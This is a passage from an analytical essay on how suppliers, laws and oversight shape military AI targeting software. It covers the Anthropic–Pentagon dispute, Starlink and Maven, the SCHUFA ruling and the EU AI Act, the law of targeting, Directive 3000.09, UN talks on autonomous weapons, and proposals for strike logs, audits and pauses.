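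Still, this does not mean that a company must sell its product for every use Congress has not forbidden. An "any lawful use" term also gives a good deal of power to the officials who interpret the law, often in secret. The strongest objection to the Pentagon's conduct is that it penalised Anthropic with a designation when, as both sides agree, it could have bought another model. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If suppliers cannot safely refuse a term, licence terms will no longer limit what the government does.

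### Google and Starlink

In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work for the Pentagon's Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company said it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019, and published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons. The Pentagon had nine months to find other suppliers, and the project continued. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, and that December its Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI.

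Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, has been essential to Ukrainian units since 2022. In September that year, Ukraine asked SpaceX to provide coverage near Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet, and Musk refused. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off existing coverage, then corrected this to say the service had never been active there.

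In July 2025, Reuters reported a more serious case. Its sources said that in late September 2022, Musk ordered a cut in coverage in areas including part of the Kherson region, while Ukrainian forces were advancing there. Troops lost contact and drones stopped transmitting, and a Ukrainian official said an attempt to encircle Russian forces failed as a result. SpaceX suggested the report was inaccurate.

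If both accounts are right, Musk declined to extend service near Crimea, where Ukraine could have planned without it, but at Kherson he withdrew service that soldiers were already using in battle.

| | Google: refusal to build | Anthropic: contractual limit | Starlink at Kherson: service withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the company held back** | Further work on image recognition | Permission for two uses | A working connection |
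| **Could the user ignore it?** | No, but another company could do the work | Yes, by breaking the contract | No |
| **Warning** | Nine months | Months of negotiation | Reportedly none |
| **Who felt it first** | A project office | Contract negotiators | Troops in the field |

Of the three, withholding a service gives a company the most power over a battle, because it works immediately and nobody else has to cooperate. Anthropic had the least technical control but received by far the harshest official response. The US government seems to have objected more to a supplier setting terms in public than to how much the supplier could stop.

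SpaceX's control can also help an army. In February 2026 the company worked with Ukraine's defence ministry to limit service to terminals on an approved list, which cut off many that Russian troops were using. Ukraine needed the company's agreement to do this.

### The cost of leaving

The Pentagon replaced Claude fairly quickly. In September 2026 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He said depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because a supplier can also fall behind its competitors.

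Trade associations told the California court that the measures had also harmed other companies by leading to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that some firms had to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Users' experience is harder to assess. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to missing features, such as the ability to build agents or connect the model to an inbox, so a better model would close only part of the gap.

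Maven would be much harder to replace than a language model. A model takes in text and returns text, so engineers can often connect a different one to the same platform, although they need to test the new one. The platform holds the target lists, the links to data sources and the procedures that staff have built around them. People who knew the systems it replaced also move to other jobs. Retraining 100,000 users for one day each would take about 450 working years of 220 days.

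Using several models in Maven therefore gives the Pentagon more bargaining power over the companies that make them, but not over Palantir. It may even strengthen Palantir's position, because all the models are used through its platform.

Allies have the same problem with American equipment. In March 2025 the F-35 programme office denied that the fighter had a kill switch, but most foreign operators depend on the United States for software updates. Without them, an aircraft gradually becomes less useful against new air defences. The D.C. judges made a similar point about Claude.

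### State-owned and open systems

A state can avoid some of this by building its own software, as Ukraine did with Delta, its battlefield information system, and France with the language model Berthier. Its own engineers can then change a default or correct a fault without negotiating with a supplier. However, the state has to recruit and keep those engineers, and its software may be worse than what it could buy. Owning the software also doesn't give the state control over the other systems needed to use it, such as Starlink, through which many Ukrainian units reach Delta.

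An open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its numerical settings, gives an army some of the same independence for less money. The army can run a copy on its own servers, retrain it to remove refusals, and keep using it if the developer objects. But the copy will become outdated, and the army will then need either the developer's next version or the means to train its own model.

For most forces, the most practical option is probably to own the data and the interfaces between the system's parts, and to buy the rest. If the state controls the format of target records, and any supplier may build to the same published interface, the state can replace one part at a time. Congress requires major American weapons programmes to use such modular design where practicable. Modular design costs more at the start, and suppliers have little reason to make it easy.

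A state that owns its software can still use it badly. The Australian government controlled Robodebt's rules, and no supplier could veto income averaging.

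## Legal duties and responsibility for decisions made with software

Unlike a licence, which binds only the parties who signed it, a law can also bind a state that writes its own software. But many laws apply only to a "decision" or a "weapon", and software that advises people may count as neither. European judges faced this problem in 2023, in a case about a loan.

### When a credit score is a decision

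Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal consequences for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly agrees. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

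European data protection authorities advise that a human reviewer takes a decision outside the rules on "solely" automated decisions only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change it. Otherwise, an organisation could avoid the rules by paying a clerk to confirm whatever the computer proposes. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court took the same view in a case brought by drivers who had lost their Uber accounts, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

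The loan case was harder because one company ran the software and another refused the loan. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A lender turned down an applicant known in the case as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA what data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also said that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions.

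The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence in December 2023. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculation. It also relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases, so the score seriously affected the applicant. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

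The ruling did not ban credit scoring, because one of the exceptions may apply. It left "draws strongly" undefined. A lender that rejects 98% of people with low scores clearly draws strongly on the scores, but it is harder to say whether one that reads their payslips and then rejects 60% does.

### The AI Act and its military exclusion

Article 22 concerns individual decisions. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates how companies design systems. It classes most credit scoring, along with software for recruitment and public benefits, as "high-risk". The Act's Article 14 requires suppliers to build these systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with suitable training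 and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

The EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies it. Its preamble calls public international law the more suitable framework for military AI. Because the exclusion depends on the use, the Act doesn't apply to a model that recognises vehicles in drone footage when an army uses it to find targets, but it can apply when the police use the same model.

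### What the law of targeting asks

International law imposes duties that apply to every attack, whatever technology an army uses, but it has no equivalent of Article 14 for targeting software. The fullest statement of these duties is in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but both accept the basic duties as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

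**Distinction** means that an army may direct attacks only at military targets. A building qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An entry in a target database may therefore be out of date by the time of an attack. If there is doubt about a school or a house, it must be presumed civilian under the protocol. The protocol doesn't define how much doubt is enough, so a score of 85 out of 100 cannot settle whether the building is a lawful target. The ICRC insists that technical indicators can never replace a person's judgement about whether a target is lawful.

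**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but whether the harm would be excessive is a value judgement. A general limit set in advance, such as the 15 or 20 civilian deaths that two Israeli officers described, cannot reflect what a particular strike would achieve.

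The duty to take **precautions** requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so better software can make this duty more demanding. A commander in 1999 could argue that comparing old and new satellite pictures of every target would take too long, but that argument is weak if the army has software that can do it in seconds.

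Commanders must also assess information from all available sources. The ICRC concludes that a single system's output is unlikely to be enough. It points out that one program may now combine steps that different people used to perform, leaving the user only to decide whether to trust the result. It also notes that armed forces already recognise "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. A fast recommendation does not excuse a hasty strike when commanders could wait without disadvantage.

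All these duties fall on people, and the ICRC says nobody can transfer them to a machine. But it concedes that the way people use these systems may make it harder to hold individuals criminally responsible. Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. An officer who approves a strike based on an out-of-date record may have acted in good faith, and the analyst who failed to update the record may never have known about the planned strike.

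### Directive 3000.09

American policy has much more detailed rules for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires that weapons be tested realistically against an enemy who adapts, and that trained operators can readily understand their screens. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each shot. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before troops receive them. A ship's defensive gun that a crew can override does not need this review.

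The directive covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. It also covers "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, though they may find targets, rank them and draw the operator's attention to them. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". A missile launcher that ranks targets for its own crew is therefore covered, but a separate platform that ranks targets for a whole headquarters probably is not, even though it may influence thousands of strikes.

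The directive aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets. That definition fits a missile that turns towards the wrong ship, but it fits the Minab strike less well because commanders intended to hit that building and were wrong about what it was.

The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles and requires officials to issue guidance on testing it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* therefore goes too far in stating that the directive does not cover the use of AI. The directive does fall short in its reach, because it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

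On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline fell on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions needed tightening but not replacing. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS he feared the department would change its policy too fast, without thinking through the consequences.

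CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes broadening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that commands weapons. It argues that software which combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike is making the lethal decision, so rules that cover only the drone leave out the system that makes that decision. This argument is persuasive for automated command. But the proposed definition still requires the software to act "without further intervention by a human operator", so a platform such as Maven would fall outside it as long as an officer had to press "approve".

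A bill from the House Armed Services Committee comes closer to closing the gap. According to Hudson, it would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that "support or materially influence" planning, target development and recommendations to attack. That wording resembles the European court's "draws strongly" because both tests depend on how the software affects the person who decides. A Senate panel has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today).

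### The UN talks of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, most of them wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. But the treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

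The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough, according to *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut back overnight. The original proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, 21 November, the draft proposed to "negotiate" an "instrument" with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those terms. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

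A group of experts will draft this instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss government and its ambassador, who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Løvold thinks the process gives Russia and the United States what they wanted, since either can veto a binding result.

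The change of verb may matter less than critics suggest. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a proposal from Russia, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a treaty. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the weapons experts don't know what kind of document they are drafting. States that want a ban can also negotiate one outside the forum, as others did with the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties bind only the countries that joined, which do not include Russia or the United States.

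Even if the Geneva talks had produced a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would still not have covered most targeting software. The UN guidance that JURIST cites defines these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A treaty using that definition might cover a drone that chooses its own target, but not a program that recommends the same target to an officer.

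### Can anyone fairly take the blame?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". It is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee and control, but a learning machine can acquire behaviour that its programmers did not write and its operators cannot predict. Neither group therefore seems fully to blame for what the machine does, and blaming the machine achieves nothing.

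The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this argument to weapons in 2007. He considered an autonomous weapon that attacks soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers may have warned that it could make mistakes, its commander could not control its choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Since fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

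The argument is strongest when the software's behavior surprises everyone. None of the worst cases so far clearly meets this condition. Robodebt and Patriot followed rules that people had written, and people left an old record of the Minab school in place. Even with a learned model, somebody chooses the training examples, sets the threshold and decides to use the model for a purpose that can kill. If they cannot predict its errors, they can be at fault for using it for that purpose.

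The cases do show responsibility divided so widely that each person's share looks small. At Minab, an analyst, an intelligence agency, a headquarters and its commanders shared it. Crootof argues that the institution should answer for such mistakes because it designed the process in which they happened. In her view, asking whether that process included AI misses the main fault.

Crootof bases this on evidence that institutions can reduce such errors. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. As special operations missions harmed fewer civilians, more of the missions succeeded. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and later hired about 166 people to carry it out. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, she writes, the department abandoned the policies and eliminated the jobs.

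The law gives armed forces little reason to prevent accidental harm to civilians. War crimes generally require intent or recklessness, and a state is responsible only if it has broken an international rule. Crootof accepts both standards but says they leave civilians harmed by accidents without a legal remedy. Military contractors face little pressure either, because the government protects them from the cost of defective products. Crootof wants states to set up compensation for civilians harmed by accidents, which would also give armed forces a financial reason to prevent such harm.

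The loophole may be narrower than this suggests. A state that fails to take feasible precautions breaks the law even if nobody meant to hit a school, and the UN mission on Iran reached that conclusion about Minab. But the families have no court that can order the United States to pay. Compensation that doesn't require proof of fault would help them more than a new argument about who was to blame.

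The ICRC proposes limits that would apply before a strike, unlike compensation, which follows the harm. It says users should be able to understand and challenge a system's output, and commanders should allow them enough time to do so. It urges more caution with software that recommends an action or predicts behaviour than with software that only describes a scene. These limits address the responsibility gap because it is fairer to blame an officer who had the means to check the output. However, they are recommendations, and no treaty sets a minimum time for review.

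### The SCHUFA test applied to a target

The European judgment has no legal force over targeting, but its reasoning is a useful analogy. Palantir's position after Minab, that it was not responsible for the underlying data, resembles SCHUFA's claim that it merely informed lenders. Suppose the platform recommends a strike on Hale's warehouse, the old weapons store that now houses a food charity, and she approves it. By the court's reasoning, the recommendation would itself count as a decision if officers like Hale draw strongly on it.

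The German court inferred this from how often lenders refused people with low scores. A high approval rate is weaker evidence for targets, because most of them may be valid. Compare two invented headquarters that each receive 200 recommendations, of which ten are wrong:

| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendations approved** | 196 (98%) | 190 (95%) |
| **Valid targets approved** | 187 of 190 | 189 of 190 |
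| **Wrong targets approved** | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Headquarters A and B have almost the same approval rates, but the software has effectively made the decisions in A, while officers have made them in B. A fair test for targeting would therefore count how many wrong recommendations officers approve. An army could measure this with a simulated queue of old cases.

If headquarters A failed the test, the analogy suggests that whoever produced the recommendation should have to explain it. The intelligence agency might have to explain the record, and the supplier the ranking. This is the most valuable part of the comparison, because Hale can't explain a ranking she never saw being made.

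The comparison fails in other ways. OQ could demand an explanation and contest the score, but an army cannot warn the people in a weapons store that it has listed them, and an appeal after the strike would come too late for anyone it killed. Drawing strongly on software is also sometimes right, as when a crew has 50 seconds to stop a missile. Above all, treating the recommendation as a decision must not relieve the commander of responsibility, but should add a duty for the people who built the list.

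### Logs, audits and pauses

Reformers have made several proposals for finding out what software did and keeping it from happening again, including logging the use of AI in every strike. For Hale's warehouse, the log would include the software version, the date of each record the software used, the recommendation and its rank, any warnings on the screen, and how long Hale had the case open. With such a log, Central Command could have said whether software proposed the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Logs would also let researchers with access compare strikes with and without AI, a comparison the Somalia study lacked.

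Logging should take fairly little extra work, since the platform already handles most of this information. Directive 3000.09 also requires weapons to use technology that relevant staff can audit. But a log can show that Hale had a picture open for 86 seconds, not whether she looked at it properly. A stolen log could also help an enemy, so an army would have to guard it like other targeting records.

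Somebody also has to read the logs, and an independent auditor could do this after a strike or check the target list before one. Suppose 3% of the entries in a target database are out of date. If an auditor picks 200 at random and compares them with current images, the chance of finding at least one outdated entry is 1 − 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. The audit would probably not find the particular school, but it would show before anyone fired that the list needed correcting. If only 0.5% of entries were out of date, a sample of the same size would miss them all about 37% of the time.

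An audit's effect also depends on who receives the results. The officer who led the Minab inquiry submitted the findings to Central Command itself, and they remain unpublished. An auditor who also reported to Congress would be harder to ignore.

Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" for military AI. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to suspend its use of the AI system in similar missions, order an independent review and publicly explain the system's role. Hudson models the rule on the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new features once its service has failed too often. According to Hudson, the Red Cross has also recommended retesting or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability or legality.

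A rule triggered by proof of fault would take effect too late. The first reports that an inquiry had found the United States responsible for Minab came 11 days after the strike. At the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, American forces would have hit about 3,700 more targets in that time. Credible evidence of a destroyed school, by contrast, was available almost at once.

Commanders object, with good reason, that a pause could leave their own troops exposed and that an enemy might fake evidence to cause one. Limiting the rule to similar missions partly answers this objection. After Minab, the military could have stopped striking buildings whose records nobody had recently checked, while still using the software against missiles in flight. Pausing one program might also fail to fix the cause. If staff turned off Maven and planned by hand from the same database, they would still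 be using the old entries.

| | Log for each strike | Independent audit | Pause after grave harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minab school** | Could show which warnings commanders saw | Could have exposed the old records before the war | Could have protected other buildings with old records |
| **Death of al-Rawi** | Could show whether software proposed the target | Could check the military's answer | Might not apply to a single death |
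| **Main weakness** | Useless if nobody reads it | Needs access to secrets and freedom to report | Interrupts operations, perhaps on false evidence |

Logging should come first, because auditors need the records and it is hard to limit a pause sensibly without knowing which strikes used the same software. Hudson notes that the House bill would not require a pause or a public explanation. None of the three measures would pay the families in Minab, who would still need something like Crootof's proposed compensation scheme.
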